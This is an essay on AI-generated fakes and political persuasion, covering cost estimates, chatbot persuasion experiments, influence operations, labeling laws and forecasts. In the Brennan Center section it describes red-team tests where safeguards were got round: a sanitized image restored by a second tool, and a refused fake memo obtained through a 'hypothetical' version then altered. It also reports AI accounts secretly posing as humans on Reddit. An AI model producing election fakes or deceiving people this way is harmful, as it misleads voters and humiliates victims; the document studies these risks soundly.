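Most of the remaining cost was the checker's wages. The models of 2026 are much more reliable, so a propagandist who stopped checking could get close to the one-cent figure, about 98% less than Musser's average. But Musser estimated only the cost of writing. He noted that maintaining a large network of fake accounts often costs more than producing the content, which puts text propaganda closer to the $20,000 example than to the ten-cent one.

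Musser also concluded that AI companies could make propaganda more expensive by monitoring for misuse and closing accounts if theirs were the only models. But if a propagandist could switch to a freely downloadable model that was 90% as good, the best possible monitoring would add less than $250,000 to the cost of ten million posts.

Safeguards on images seem to add even less to the cost of making a fake. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed 2026) describes tests in which the Brennan Center got convincing false election content from every AI tool it tried. When the researchers asked Runway's tool for a picture of someone tampering with mail ballots, it replaced the ballots with ordinary mail. They then uploaded the image to Google's Gemini, which put the ballots back when asked, so getting around the safeguard took one extra request. Not every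 test went this way, though. By October, ChatGPT was answering such requests with cartoons.

A newer estimate includes the cost of getting people's attention. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) uses two survey experiments and a simulation to compare chatbots with traditional campaigning. It estimates that persuading one voter costs $48 to $74 with a chatbot and $100 with a traditional campaign. That saving of about a quarter to a half is much smaller than the fall in the cost of writing. According to the paper, traditional methods are currently much easier to scale up.

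### Can a chatbot change a voter's mind?

An altered photograph is the same for everyone who sees it, whereas a chatbot can adapt what it says to each person and answer their objections. Canvassers, salespeople and swindlers have always done the same, so they are a better precedent for a persuasive chatbot than Photoshop is.

In Kalla and Broockman's 49 field experiments, which covered doorstep visits, phone calls and letters as well as advertising, campaign contact had an average effect of zero on people's choice of candidate in general elections. Campaigns did persuade some voters when they made contact long before election day and the researchers measured the effect straight away, but it then faded. Campaigns could also persuade people when a candidate held an unusually unpopular position and the campaign worked hard to find the voters who would mind. A good conversation can have a more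 lasting effect on other attitudes. In separate work from 2016, the same two researchers found that a doorstep conversation of about ten minutes reduced prejudice against transgender people for at least three months.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports by far the largest test of chatbot persuasion. In three experiments, 76,977 British adults talked with one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after exchanging messages with a model set up to persuade them. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. Compared with a control group, participants moved 9.4 points towards the model's side in the average condition. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move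 people 15.9 points, and those who initially disagreed 26.5 points. One month after participants talked with OpenAI's GPT-4o, between 36% and 42% of the original effect remained.

These are points on a scale of agreement and can't be read as votes, because someone who moves from 30 to 40 on a tax proposal still opposes it.

Lin and colleagues, writing in *Nature* in December 2025, tested whether chatbots could change people's views of candidates, which is closer to what Kalla and Broockman studied. About two months before the 2024 US election, more than 2,300 Americans talked with a chatbot that argued for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. The pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, and the pro-Trump chatbot moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards him. Similar experiments with 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles before their 2025 elections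 moved opposition voters by about 10 points. The US effects were smaller perhaps because Americans had already heard most of the arguments about Trump. Part of the effect lasted more than a month, according to *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024, since updated), a research survey.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, then tested whether a chatbot was more persuasive than a skilled human. They paid several kinds of people to argue with members of the public by text message and offered prizes of up to £1,000 for the best. These included debaters who had all reached at least the semi-final of a major international competition, and who chose the issues.

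| Persuader | Average shift towards the persuader's side |
|---|---|
| Randomly chosen members of the public | 4.7 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching against the AI | 9.7 points |
| AI | About 13 to 14 points |

No individual human did better than the AI's average. Among people who initially disagreed, 48% of those who talked with the AI ended up agreeing with it, compared with 24% to 34% for the human groups.

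Hackenburg and colleagues followed up with the participants five to ten months later. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of the human persuaders was no longer detectable. A shift of 1.9 points after that long is impressive for one short chat. But it is small enough to be consistent with Kalla and Broockman's results, especially since most voters know less about a policy proposal than about a presidential candidate and should be easier to persuade about the proposal.

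Attitudes may not be the best measure of persuasion. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) found that a conversation with an AI raised the share of people who signed a real petition by 19.7 percentage points. It found no correlation between how much a conversation changed people's attitudes and how much it changed what they did. In a comparison with human persuaders, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The AI raised the average gift by 21 pence, and professional fundraisers raised it by 7 pence. Signing a petition or giving a few pence on the spot is much easier than going out to vote, but campaigns that want signatures or small donations have good reason to be interested in these results.

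### How much does tailoring add?

Tailoring messages to each person did little to make AI more persuasive in the 2025 experiments, though people often worry that AI will persuade by knowing each person's weak points. Hackenburg and colleagues gave some models each participant's original opinion and the reasons for it, and trained others on details such as age, gender and party as well. Tailoring added 0.43 points to the persuasive effect on average, and every version added less than one point.

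Participants' views moved 41% further after a chat with GPT-4o than after reading a 200-word message it had written. With GPT-4.5, a later model, the difference was 52%. Some of this may come from answering each person's own objections, but a nine-minute chat also contains far more material than a 200-word message, so adaptation can't explain all of the difference.

The AI's persuasiveness does seem to depend mostly on how much material it provides. Telling a model to offer plenty of facts and evidence worked better than telling it to use stories, moral appeals or the listening techniques of good canvassers. In the contest with debaters, the AI's replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims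 per conversation instead of about 37, and its advantage over the coached debaters disappeared.

In the 2025 experiments, 81% of the models' claims were accurate overall, but nearly 30% were inaccurate in the most persuasive conditions. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 78% to 62% when the researchers told it to rely on information. The errors don't appear to have been what persuaded people, since models told to make things up were no more convincing. The claims in Lin's experiments were also mostly accurate, although chatbots arguing for right-leaning candidates made more false ones in all three countries. In the 2026 contest, participants' sense of whether a partner had lied was almost unrelated to how many false claims that partner had made.

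All this concerns strangers arguing about politics. We can infer little from it about much more effective tailoring, such as a cloned voice asking a grandmother for bail money, or about a chatbot that someone has confided in for a year.

### Would it work on people who aren't paid to listen?

The participants in these experiments had signed up for online surveys and were paid to take part. Those in the 2025 experiments could leave after two exchanges and stayed for seven on average, so many seem to have found the conversation interesting. But they had still sat down to answer questions, with nothing else competing for their attention.

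A campaign's chatbot can only persuade people who will talk to it. Suppose, with invented figures, that a campaign invites 100,000 voters to chat, 1% of them hold a full conversation, and one in 20 of those changes sides. The campaign wins 50 votes, or about seven if only a seventh of the effect lasts until election day. An experiment that starts with the conversation would measure the one in 20 but leave out the 99,000 people who ignored the invitation. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* describes an estimate that chatbots are about as persuasive per person as human-made video advertisements, but that the high cost of getting voters to engage with them limits their use.

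Most of these experiments also left out the opposing campaign. Participants heard a chatbot argue one side and gave their opinion within minutes, whereas voters hear from both parties for weeks before an election, and both parties can use chatbots.

Still, *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) compared chatbots directly with standard campaign advertisements and concluded that AI can be a powerful alternative. Hundreds of millions of people already talk to general-purpose chatbots every week, sometimes about politics, so the companies that run them don't need to coax anyone into a conversation, and for them *d* is practically zero. If one of these companies slanted its chatbot's answers, it would reach an audience that no campaign could afford.

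The most relevant evidence is a field experiment, *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (November 2026). Its result agrees with Kalla and Broockman's findings and suggests that the large effects seen in laboratories don't carry over easily. But it is only one experiment, and "little effect" doesn't mean none. Stealth may also make a chatbot less persuasive, because one that has to hide its purpose can't easily present people with 37 claims in 15 minutes.

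### Invented journalists

Another way to lower *d* is to use an audience that somebody else has already built. In October 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* described two influence campaigns that tried this, one Russian and one linked to Iran.

The Iranian operation, which OpenAI called "Bogus Bylines", invented seven journalists. Iran Journal's *Erfundene Journalisten* (2026) reports that the operators wrote their instructions to ChatGPT in Persian and had it check and rework articles about world politics and the Middle East. They also had it write the covering letters to editors. They offered the articles to small and medium-sized online outlets around the world under names such as "Sophia Gonzalez" and "Michael Harrison". The invented journalists had matching social media accounts and biographies that mostly placed them in the United States.

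About a dozen outlets published nearly 100 of the articles between July 2025 and October 2026. Ahmed reports that Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, said the copy "looked and felt and read authentic". One outlet that shared the articles had almost two million followers on Facebook. This is much better distribution than most fake accounts get, and the outlets provided it for free.

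Whether AI was essential is less clear. A hundred articles in 16 months is about six a month, which one competent freelance writer could manage. The operators probably lacked good English and a feel for what editors want. The Jerusalem Post (2026) reports OpenAI's view that AI had given such operators greater fluency and editorial ability, along with scale and efficiency. OpenAI had blocked all the accounts by August, but the latest article appeared in October. The operators may have sold it earlier or carried on with a different tool.

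OpenAI rates the spread of such campaigns on a scale from 1 to 6. It rated the articles 4, which means roughly that the campaign's material had spread from social media to the press. The scale measures reach, and nobody has published figures on how many people read the articles or how many changed their minds about Iran.

OpenAI rated the same operation's social media comments at only 2. Most got a handful of likes, many from the operation's own accounts. In internal reports, the operators counted views of the posts they had commented under as views of the comments, which OpenAI called misleading. Somebody was presumably paying for those reports, which would give the operators a reason to exaggerate, so researchers who rely on leaked documents may overestimate a campaign's success.

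A Russian influence operation was built around a fake think tank with real employees, according to CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation* (2026). AI could write the think tank's output for almost nothing, but the operators evidently still thought it worth employing real people.

### Would thousands of AI accounts be different?

Cheap personas on social media have mostly failed so far. OpenAI (2025) described an Iranian operation whose accounts posed as Latinos and praised Iran's military power. A typical post got 150 to 350 views and no likes, shares or comments. In May 2024 Ben Nimmo, who investigates these campaigns for OpenAI, said that AI didn't solve their main problem of getting content in front of people in a credible way, according to a news story carried by the broadcaster Michigan Public. The invented journalists are the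 best evidence since then that some operators have found a partial solution.

As with older fakes, we know only about the campaigns that somebody caught, and investigators at an AI company see only what passes through their own systems. The Russian operation described in OpenAI's *Operation “Stop News”* (2025) made its videos with other companies' tools, and it had resumed work after OpenAI first exposed it in 2024.

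In January 2026 Daniel Thilo Schroeder, Jonas Kunst and colleagues warned in *Science* about a more ambitious version, which they called malicious AI swarms. In a swarm, a large group of AI-run accounts would each keep a consistent identity and memory. They would coordinate with one another, respond to real users and adjust to whatever gets a reaction, with hardly any human supervision. Such accounts could influence people without winning arguments by making a fringe opinion look popular, since people tend to take notice of what others seem to believe.

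Earlier bots were also used to create fake crowds, but they were fairly easy to spot because they repeated themselves and couldn't hold a conversation. A swarm could avoid both faults. It would still need thousands of accounts that the platforms didn't delete, and accounts were the main expense when Musser estimated the costs. The warning is therefore well founded as a description of what the technology can do, but much less so as a forecast of how many people a swarm would reach.

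The nearest thing to a trial took place on Reddit, where University of Zurich researchers secretly ran AI accounts that posted more than 1,700 comments on the forum r/changemyview over several months. Some of the accounts posed as people with relevant experience, such as a trauma counsellor. In a draft, the researchers reported that the AI comments were three to six times as likely as human users' comments to earn an acknowledgement that someone's view had changed. The experiment became public in 2025, and the researchers decided not to publish after an outcry over the deception.

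The experiment shows that AI personas can pass as human among unpaid strangers and hold their attention. But people go to that forum to have their views challenged, and they were already reading the thread. An operator trying to sway an ordinary electorate would first have to find an audience among people who hadn't asked for an argument.

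## Do norms and laws still have time to catch up?

Earlier tools for faking did limited damage partly because people responded to them. Newspapers came to punish faking, and mail providers built spam filters. The recorded harm from those tools is therefore what remained after people had adapted. A forecaster who uses it as a base rate for synthetic media assumes that people will adapt just as well this time, and quickly enough to keep up.

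Suppose a new kind of fake harms 1,000 people in its first year and an effective response takes eight years (both figures are invented). If the annual number of victims grows by 10% a year, it will be about 2,100 when the response arrives. If it doubles every year, it will be 256,000, and the response would have to arrive within about 13 months to hold it to 2,100. Few harms double for eight years in a row, but a delay that allowed little harm from a slow-spreading tool could allow much more from a fast-spreading one.

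### The bill of 1912

The US Senate's 1912 bill against fraudulent photographs was an early attempt to adapt through law. People already knew that photographs could mislead. According to Pessimists Archive, the *New-York Tribune* had called the belief that photographs don't lie an "exploded notion" in 1897.

In 1911 a US attorney ordered Washington's photographers to stop selling tourists fake pictures of themselves with President Taft. The White House refused one shop's request for approval to continue. No law prohibited the pictures, but official pressure seems to have worked for a while.

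After a suspected trafficker reportedly used one of the souvenir photographs to win his victims' trust, the Justice Department drafted a bill, which Senator Lodge introduced on 29 July 1912. The bill would have made it a crime to "make, sell, publish, or show" a fraudulent or untrue photograph of anyone who hadn't given permission. The maximum fine was $1,000, about $32,000 in today's money. A Pennsylvania newspaper welcomed the bill and called for state laws against "photographic crimes" as well.

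The magazine *American Photography* called the bill "indefensible" because it would leave photographers and publishers "continually liable to blackmailing suits", presumably from people who demanded money by claiming they had never agreed to a picture. The worry was reasonable, since portrait studios routinely retouched their work and a photograph without its subject's wrinkles is arguably "untrue".

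Under the bill, a picture's legality would have depended on whether its subject had agreed to it, which has little to do with whether the picture deceives or hurts anyone. A picture of Taft riding a carabao, the national animal of the Philippines, appeared in 1913, possibly to win goodwill there. The researcher Bob Couttie later found a 1908 photograph of Taft in an identical pose on a horse. The carabao picture was probably meant to deceive, but the bill would have allowed it if Taft had approved.

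The Senate apparently never voted on the bill. In March 1913, within days of Woodrow Wilson's inauguration, a newspaper reported that fake pictures with the new president were on sale in the capital.

Pessimists Archive argues that the bill was too broad and that fake nudes could have been illegal for more than a century. A narrower bill might have banned only sexual fakes and the use of fake photographs to cheat or threaten people. Fraud and blackmail were already crimes, so banning that use would have added little. But the ban on sexual fakes would have filled a gap in the law, and respectable photographers could hardly have objected to it.

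Such a law probably wouldn't have prevented most of the sexual fakes made after 2017. Their makers were often anonymous, and a law written in 1912 wouldn't have required websites to remove anything. But it would have saved time, because legislators could have started with how to enforce the ban rather than whether to have one.

### How long did earlier responses take?

The table compares several responses. The starting dates are approximate.

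| What spread | Response | Delay | Did the response work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs printed directly in newspapers, from 1880 | Press norm against faking, from the late 1890s | About 20 years to form, and longer to take hold | Probably, though nobody measured it |
| Digital retouching in magazines, from 1982 | Digital ethics statement by the US press photographers' association, 1991 | 9 years | Newspapers have dismissed offenders, but nobody knows how many they missed |
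| Commercial spam, from 1994 | Blacklists from 1997, statistical filters from about 2002 | 3 to 8 years | Yes, researchers measured it |
| Commercial spam, from 1994 | US CAN-SPAM Act, 2003 | 9 years | Doubtful, since most email was still spam years later |
| Deepfakes, from 2017 | First US state laws on sexual deepfakes, 2019 | 2 years | Not shown |
| Deepfakes, from 2017 | Take It Down Act, May 2025 | More than 7 years | Not shown |
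| Nudify apps, from June 2019 | EU ban, December 2026 | More than 7 years | Too early to tell |

Spam filters have the best evidence, including the results of Kanich and colleagues, partly because a mail provider can count what it blocks.

The length of these delays depends on which event one counts from. The Take It Down Act came more than seven years after the first deepfakes but 134 years after the arrest of the Chicago gang that sold fake nudes. The slow responses also don't prove that legislators can't move quickly, since some of them may not have considered the problem urgent.

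Existing norms and laws can work much faster than the table suggests. In March 2024, Kensington Palace released an edited family portrait of the Princess of Wales. The same day, news agencies noticed signs of editing and told newspapers to withdraw it, following standards that their profession had taken decades to build (The Conversation, 2024).

American regulators reacted quickly when calls using a cloned voice of Joe Biden told New Hampshire Democrats not to vote in January 2024. Within three weeks, the Federal Communications Commission announced that a 1991 law on calls with artificial voices covered AI-cloned ones, so it didn't need a new law from Congress.

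The time available to adapt matters most for harms that existing rules don't cover. Fraud laws already applied to scams using cloned voices when the technology appeared, but federal criminal law gave adult victims of sexual fakes little protection until 2025.

### Is the technology moving faster than the response?

When the first deepfakes appeared, making one was a hobbyist's project that needed many pictures of a face. By the time the Take It Down Act passed, it took a few seconds and a single photograph. Advice to the public goes out of date even faster. In 2024, voters could look for people with too many fingers or short videos shot from a single angle (The American Prospect, 2026). Chatbot use has also spread quickly, from a third of US adults in 2024 to about half in June 2026, according to a Pew survey cited in States United's *AI and Elections* (2026).

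More than two dozen US states have passed laws on deepfakes in election campaigns, but most only require disclosure. Sarah Kreps told The American Prospect that the technology moves so fast that legislators end up "addressing yesterday's problems". This is a good objection to laws that describe a particular technique, but it applies less to laws that describe a harm. The Take It Down Act, for example, covers fakes made with Photoshop as well as AI, and should also cover those made with later tools.

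Some norms have recently weakened instead of catching up. In 2024, campaign staff worried that voters would punish them for using AI. In January 2026, according to The American Prospect, a White House account posted a photograph of a protester that someone had altered to darken her skin and show her crying. Columbia Journalism Review's *Cuomo Deepfaked Himself. You Can Too* (2025) describes an analysis of how platforms were normalizing AI video of public figures, which had once been off-limits.

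Companies have also let some of their earlier measures lapse. In February 2024 the main AI and social media companies signed an accord in Munich, promising to limit the effect of deceptive AI on elections. In *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms* (Hendrix, 2026), Lawrence Norden of the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, says that the accord's website seems to have disappeared and that he has seen no recent reports on the companies' progress. Meta announced in January 2025 that it would end its US fact-checking programme.

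Press photographers of the 1890s had a reason to police one another because they sold accuracy. A company that sells an image generator gains customers by refusing fewer requests, so it may need outside pressure to do the same.

### The Brennan Center's tests

The Brennan Center tested popular AI tools between February and August 2026 and repeated part of the test in October, which gives some idea of how quickly companies respond.

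The researchers first posed as people attracted to election conspiracy theories, using claims from the profiles and posts of real election deniers. All six chatbots disputed every theory, even when pressed. Norden was surprised, because chatbots tend to flatter users and come to agree with them. These six did flatter the supposed conspiracy theorists, often praising their patriotism, but still gave them the facts.

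The details were less reliable. One in three answers contained a factual error, and one in three had broken or misleading links. Many of the broken links led to government pages that the Trump administration had taken down. Ahmed reports that in one case Claude correctly explained why bribing a single election worker couldn't rig an election but wrongly said that ballots are counted only when party observers are present.

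The theories were mostly familiar, such as rigged voting machines, and chatbots can draw on years of published rebuttals. Chatbots might do worse with a new rumour about a particular candidate. Norden expects the same themes to return at every election, which would make novelty less of a problem for claims about voting itself.

The researchers had far less trouble getting fakes. They asked chatbots to write a hundred prompts for images that would support false claims about elections. Most chatbots refused, but Grok wrote them, with a note that election disinformation wasn't on its list of disallowed activities. Every tool the researchers then tried produced some convincing fakes.

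Sometimes a chatbot refused a request but offered an alternative that could be used to get around the refusal. One version of ChatGPT wouldn't forge a memo from the Department of Homeland Security, but it offered to make one from the "Department of Hypothetical Security" and mark it as fake. A faster version of ChatGPT then removed the mark and inserted the real department's name within seconds.

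By October OpenAI had closed that gap, and ChatGPT was drawing cartoons instead of realistic fakes. *Major AI Models Are More Willing than Ever to Create Fake Election Images* (Ahmed and Doyle, 2026) found real progress at no other company. Meta AI produced a fake executive order on mail voting that it had refused to make in April. Google's Gemini no longer put a visible watermark on its pictures, though an invisible one remained (EconoTimes, *Brennan Center Finds Only One Company Improved Election Safeguards*, 2026). The other tools had changed little.

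The phrase "more willing than ever" overstates a half-year comparison in which one company improved and two got worse. An older test, the Center for Countering Digital Hate's *Fake Image Factories*, found that image generators produced election disinformation in 41% of cases, but it used different tools and prompts, so it doesn't settle the matter. None of these tests shows how often people make such fakes or whether voters believe them.

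OpenAI's change shows that a company can tighten its safeguards within months. Its competitors had the same amount of time, so their lack of progress was probably due more to priorities than to technical difficulty.

### Labels that nobody reads

In the last part of the study, the researchers asked chatbots whether AI-made images were real. Most answered wrongly, even about images they had made themselves. Some invented a story behind an image and credited the image to a real photographer.

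Image generators can mark their output in two ways, so a chatbot shouldn't have to judge by eye whether a picture is synthetic. A generator can attach metadata, a signed note in the file that records which tool made the picture, or hide an invisible watermark in the pixels that only the right software can detect. Metadata is easy to read but is lost when someone takes a screenshot, which a watermark usually survives. The EU's code of practice asks companies to combine several methods, including signed metadata, according to Cuatrecasas' *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026).

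A mark warns a viewer only if three things go right:

chance of a warning = share of fakes marked × share of marks that survive × share that someone checks

California's AI Transparency Act has required companies to put provenance data in AI-made images since 2 August 2026, but Ahmed (2026), in *Chatbots Still Bad at Spotting AI-Generated Images Despite New Law*, found that most chatbots don't check for it. The Brennan Center's results suggest that checking is a weak point, and a hypothetical example shows how much it could matter. If generators mark 90% of fakes, half of the marks survive and apps check a fifth of pictures, viewers get a warning for only 9% of fakes. If apps checked every picture, that would rise to 45%, with no improvement in the marks.

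Norden said that Gemini was the exception. After the law took effect, it began to read the metadata, reported what it found and told users to look for other evidence too. But California doesn't require companies to use marks that their competitors' tools can read. *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice on Transparency* (Massin, 2026) says Google has been working with OpenAI, Apple, NVIDIA and others on its watermark, SynthID, which could help companies' tools read each other's marks.

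The EU has briefly postponed part of its labelling rules. The AI Act was due to require machine-readable marks from 2 August 2026. An amendment adopted in July gave generators already on the market until 2 December, while newer ones had to comply from August, according to Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026). The duty to label deepfakes visibly also kept its August date, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) by AKOS, the Slovenian regulator. That duty doesn't apply to people using AI for personal, non-professional purposes, so it doesn't cover many of the people who post fakes.

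About 190 organisations, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Microsoft, had signed the voluntary code by the end of July, according to the European Commission (2026). Its published list doesn't include xAI, the maker of Grok. The law still applies to companies that don't sign, and they can face fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation.

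Even if everyone complied with labeling rules, the people most determined to deceive could use a downloaded model that adds no marks. Labels are also poorly suited to the harms with the most victims. A sexual fake humiliates its subject even when it is labeled as fake, and someone who hears a cloned voice on the telephone has no metadata to inspect. Labels are best suited to political fakes, for which there is the least evidence of harm.

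The EU's ban on tools that make intimate fakes is better suited to the problem because it applies before anyone publishes a picture. Lewis Silkin explains that it covers tools designed for this purpose, and general-purpose tools if such pictures are a foreseeable and reproducible result and the company hasn't taken reasonable precautions. A public image generator with weak safeguards could therefore break the law even though nobody built it to undress people.

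### When a warning prevents the harm

Adaptation also makes old warnings harder to judge, because a warning that led people to prevent harm may later look like a false alarm. The American Prospect says that officials, platforms and AI developers were ready in 2024 for an "AI apocalypse" that didn't arrive. Their preparations may have helped, but it's also possible that it was never coming.

A quiet election is only weak evidence that a warning was wrong if everyone was well protected. Suppose an observer thinks the warning is equally likely to be right or wrong. If it was wrong, nothing will happen. If it was right but protection is good, there is still a 90% chance that nothing will happen. A quiet election therefore lowers the probability that the warning was right only from 50% to 47%. If there was no protection, and the chance of a quiet election given a correct warning was only 20%,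 the same result would lower the probability to 17%.

The best evidence of whether a warning was justified comes from places that ignored it. Before the year 2000, governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars fixing computers that might fail when the date changed, and little went wrong. Sceptics point out that countries that spent much less also had few problems. Defenders of the spending reply that those countries used software that others had already repaired. Comparing countries to judge AI safeguards raises the same difficulty, because a restriction that OpenAI adds for American voters may also protect Bangladeshi voters.

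Failed attempts at misuse also help show whether a warning was right. Spam filters still block enormous numbers of messages, so the early warnings about junk mail were clearly right, even though most people now see little of it. OpenAI said that ChatGPT refused more than 250,000 requests for pictures of the candidates in the month before the 2024 US election, but that figure is harder to interpret because many of those users may have wanted a joke.

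Cheap fakes are a better test, because safeguards on AI tools didn't stop anyone from cutting a video or writing a false caption. People made far more cheap fakes than AI ones in 2024, and nobody has shown that they changed a result. AI fakes would probably have had little more effect, since they would have competed for the same partisan audience. PolitiFact's *Not the AI election* points out that Donald Trump spread false claims about noncitizens voting just by repeating them, and that October more than half of Americans said they were worried about noncitizens voting. This suggests that the warnings for 2024 were mostly mistaken, and that safeguards weren't the main reason the election was quiet.

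This judgement applies only to the tools and campaigns of 2024. Route Fifty's *AI's elections impact likely to grow next year, report warns* (2025) quotes Isabel Linzer of the Center for Democracy & Technology as saying that anyone who thought the danger had passed after 2024 needed to wake up. Campaigns used AI much more in 2026, while some companies' safeguards got weaker. If a careful study found that the 2026 fakes still had little effect, it would strengthen the case that safeguards weren't what limited the harm in 2024.

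## How accurate have forecasts been, and how can they be improved?

Many of the warnings about the 2024 elections can't be scored for accuracy because the people who gave them never said exactly what would happen. In April 2024, *AI deepfakes could decide the election in November, experts warn* (Hetzner, 2024) pointed out that Joe Biden had won in 2020 by just 44,000 votes in three states. A deepfake could tip a race that close, but the warning was only that this could happen, so no result in November would have proved it wrong. Diálogo Político (2025) later called such warnings "overblown or at least premature", which is almost as hard to disprove because "premature" sets no date by which the harm should have appeared.

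To be scored, a forecast needs a definite event and a deadline, and preferably a probability. Few people writing about deepfakes have made forecasts like that, and most of those who did were forecasting politics.

### Bets on a political deepfake

In 2018 the law scholar Rebecca Crootof bet that, by the end of the year, a deepfake of a political candidate would get more than two million views before anyone debunked it. Tim Hwang, who ran a Harvard-MIT programme on the ethics of AI, bet against her.

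He almost certainly won, though nobody seems to have published a record of the settlement. That December, Hwang (2018) wrote in *Don't Worry About Deepfakes. Worry About Why People Fall for Them* that deepfakes had not appeared in the US midterm elections. InformationWeek's *AI-Built Deepfake Videos Did Not Alter the Election* found no credible evidence that they had affected the result. Valley News reported after May 2019 that deepfakes had still not caused a political scandal in the United States. This evidence is all American, so it doesn't rule out a viral fake of a candidate elsewhere, but many journalists were hoping to find one and would probably have reported it.

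The bet's terms were clear enough that we can still judge it, but they were narrow. In April 2018 someone released a sexual deepfake of Rana Ayyub, an Indian journalist and human rights activist. Chesney, Citron and Farid (2020) say in *All's Clear for Deepfakes* that it was on more than half of India's mobile phones within 48 hours. That is hard to believe, since India has hundreds of millions of phones, but the video evidently spread very widely. Strangers threatened Ayyub with rape and murder and published her address, and she stopped writing for months. A video like this wouldn't have counted towards the bet, however many people saw it, because Ayyub wasn't a candidate.

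At the end of 2018, Katja Bego, a data scientist at the British innovation foundation Nesta, predicted that a malicious deepfake would cause a geopolitical incident in 2019. Nesta checked the prediction a year later, which few organisations do, and conceded that no deepfake had caused an international crisis. It added that nearly all deepfakes were pornographic and that criminals had used voice-mimicking software in a major theft. Bego had mentioned sexual abuse and crime, but she thought the geopolitical risks were higher.

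Fact-checkers at the Poynter Institute, an American journalism school, did better by predicting that the threat from deepfakes would stay mostly theoretical in 2019. Poynter's *Reflecting on fact-checking in 2019* (2019) concludes that they were right, and that cheap fakes, such as a slowed-down video of the politician Nancy Pelosi, caused the real trouble. That crude edit got over three million views, easily passing the number in Hwang's bet. But the threat was theoretical only in politics, since the women in the pornographic videos were already victims.

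Hwang also bet in his December 2018 article that deepfakes would make no significant appearance in the 2020 elections. He was right again. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, described the role of deepfakes that year as very minor.

People explained the scarcity of deepfakes in the 2020 US election in several ways, and some of the explanations have held up better than others. MPR News' *Where are the deepfakes in this presidential election?* (2020) reported that selective editing and outright lies worked well enough without deepfakes, which they still do. *Deepfakes and the 2020 US elections* credits a more active response from social networks, new laws, greater public awareness and the difficulty of getting access to AI. AI is now easy to access, and some of the networks have become less active. Someone who predicted in 2020 that political deepfakes would be rare because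 they were hard to make would have been right, but would need a different reason to make the same prediction in 2026.

### What did the crowd on Metaculus expect?

Metaculus is a website where volunteers put probabilities on future events and can revise them until a question closes. The site combines their forecasts into a community prediction, a median that accounts for when people made them. Two of its questions give a more exact record than the bets do.

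Metaculus' *Will a politician claim they lost a major election* (2023) asked whether a politician in a G20 country would blame a deepfake for losing a major election before 2025. It opened in May 2023, attracted 187 forecasters and resolved No. The community prediction of 1% that Metaculus displays is little evidence of foresight, because it dates from after the 2024 elections, when there were few chances left for anyone to make the claim.

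The score gives a better idea of what people thought earlier. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* explains that a "baseline score" compares a forecast with simply answering 50%. For a yes-or-no question, the values it lists fit the formula

score = 100 × (1 + log₂ *p*),

where *p* is the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened. A forecast of 50% scores 0, and complete confidence in the right answer scores 100. Someone who says 80% scores 68 if the event happens and −132 if it doesn't. Metaculus averages the score over the whole time the question is open, so a correct forecast in the last week can't make up for a year of wrong ones.

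The community scored −51.7 on this question, about as badly as someone who had put No at 35% and Yes at 65% throughout. The 35% comes from solving 1 + log₂ *p* = −0.517, where *p* is the constant probability given to No.

The real forecasts changed over time, so 65% isn't necessarily their average. The next table shows three simple forecast histories that would all produce a score of −51.7.

| Share of the time at 1% | Constant forecast of Yes for the rest of the time | Average forecast over the whole period |
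|---|---|---|
| None | 65% | 65% |
| A quarter | 75% | 57% |
| Half | 88% | 44% |

The longer the crowd's forecast stayed at 1%, the more confident of Yes the crowd must have been beforehand. Metaculus's formula penalizes confident mistakes heavily, so a crowd that was moderately wrong throughout could get the same score as one that was very wrong and then corrected itself. In every case, the crowd thought for a long time that the claim was more likely true than not.

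The other question, Metaculus' *In 2023 will a successful deepfake attempt causing real damage* (2022), asked whether such an attempt would make the front page of a major news source in 2023. It resolved Yes. The community prediction ended at 75% and scored 30.8, the same score as a constant forecast of about 62%.

The average of the two scores is about −10, so answering 50% to both questions would have scored slightly better. This is very weak evidence that the forecasters were bad, since a perfectly calibrated forecaster who says 65% should be wrong about a third of the time. Metaculus advises against reading much into scores on single questions.

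Neither question measured harm well. A losing politician can blame a deepfake that changed no votes, or one that never existed, so the first question could have resolved Yes without any harm, though, a little surprisingly, it didn't. The second required both real damage and front-page coverage, so it could have resolved No in a year with thousands of victims if none of their stories made the front page.

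### Were the sceptics right?

Forecasts of little harm should meet the same standard. *Deep Fakes*, a 2019 essay from the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, based such a forecast on the history of Photoshop. In 1990, the year Photoshop came out, *Newsweek* warned that people with something to hide would no longer need to worry about photographers. According to the essay, the predicted crisis never came because people learned about the technology and adapted.

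Bad fakes helped the public learn about photo manipulation. In June 1994 *Time* magazine darkened O. J. Simpson's police photograph for its cover, while *Newsweek* printed the original. The two sat side by side in shops, so anyone could see what *Time* had done. The essay expected clumsy deepfakes to educate the public in the same way. It predicted that once people were aware of deepfakes, the harms would "fail to materialize to the extent predicted". This is vague, because different people had predicted different amounts of harm, but we can judge it roughly for each kind of harm.

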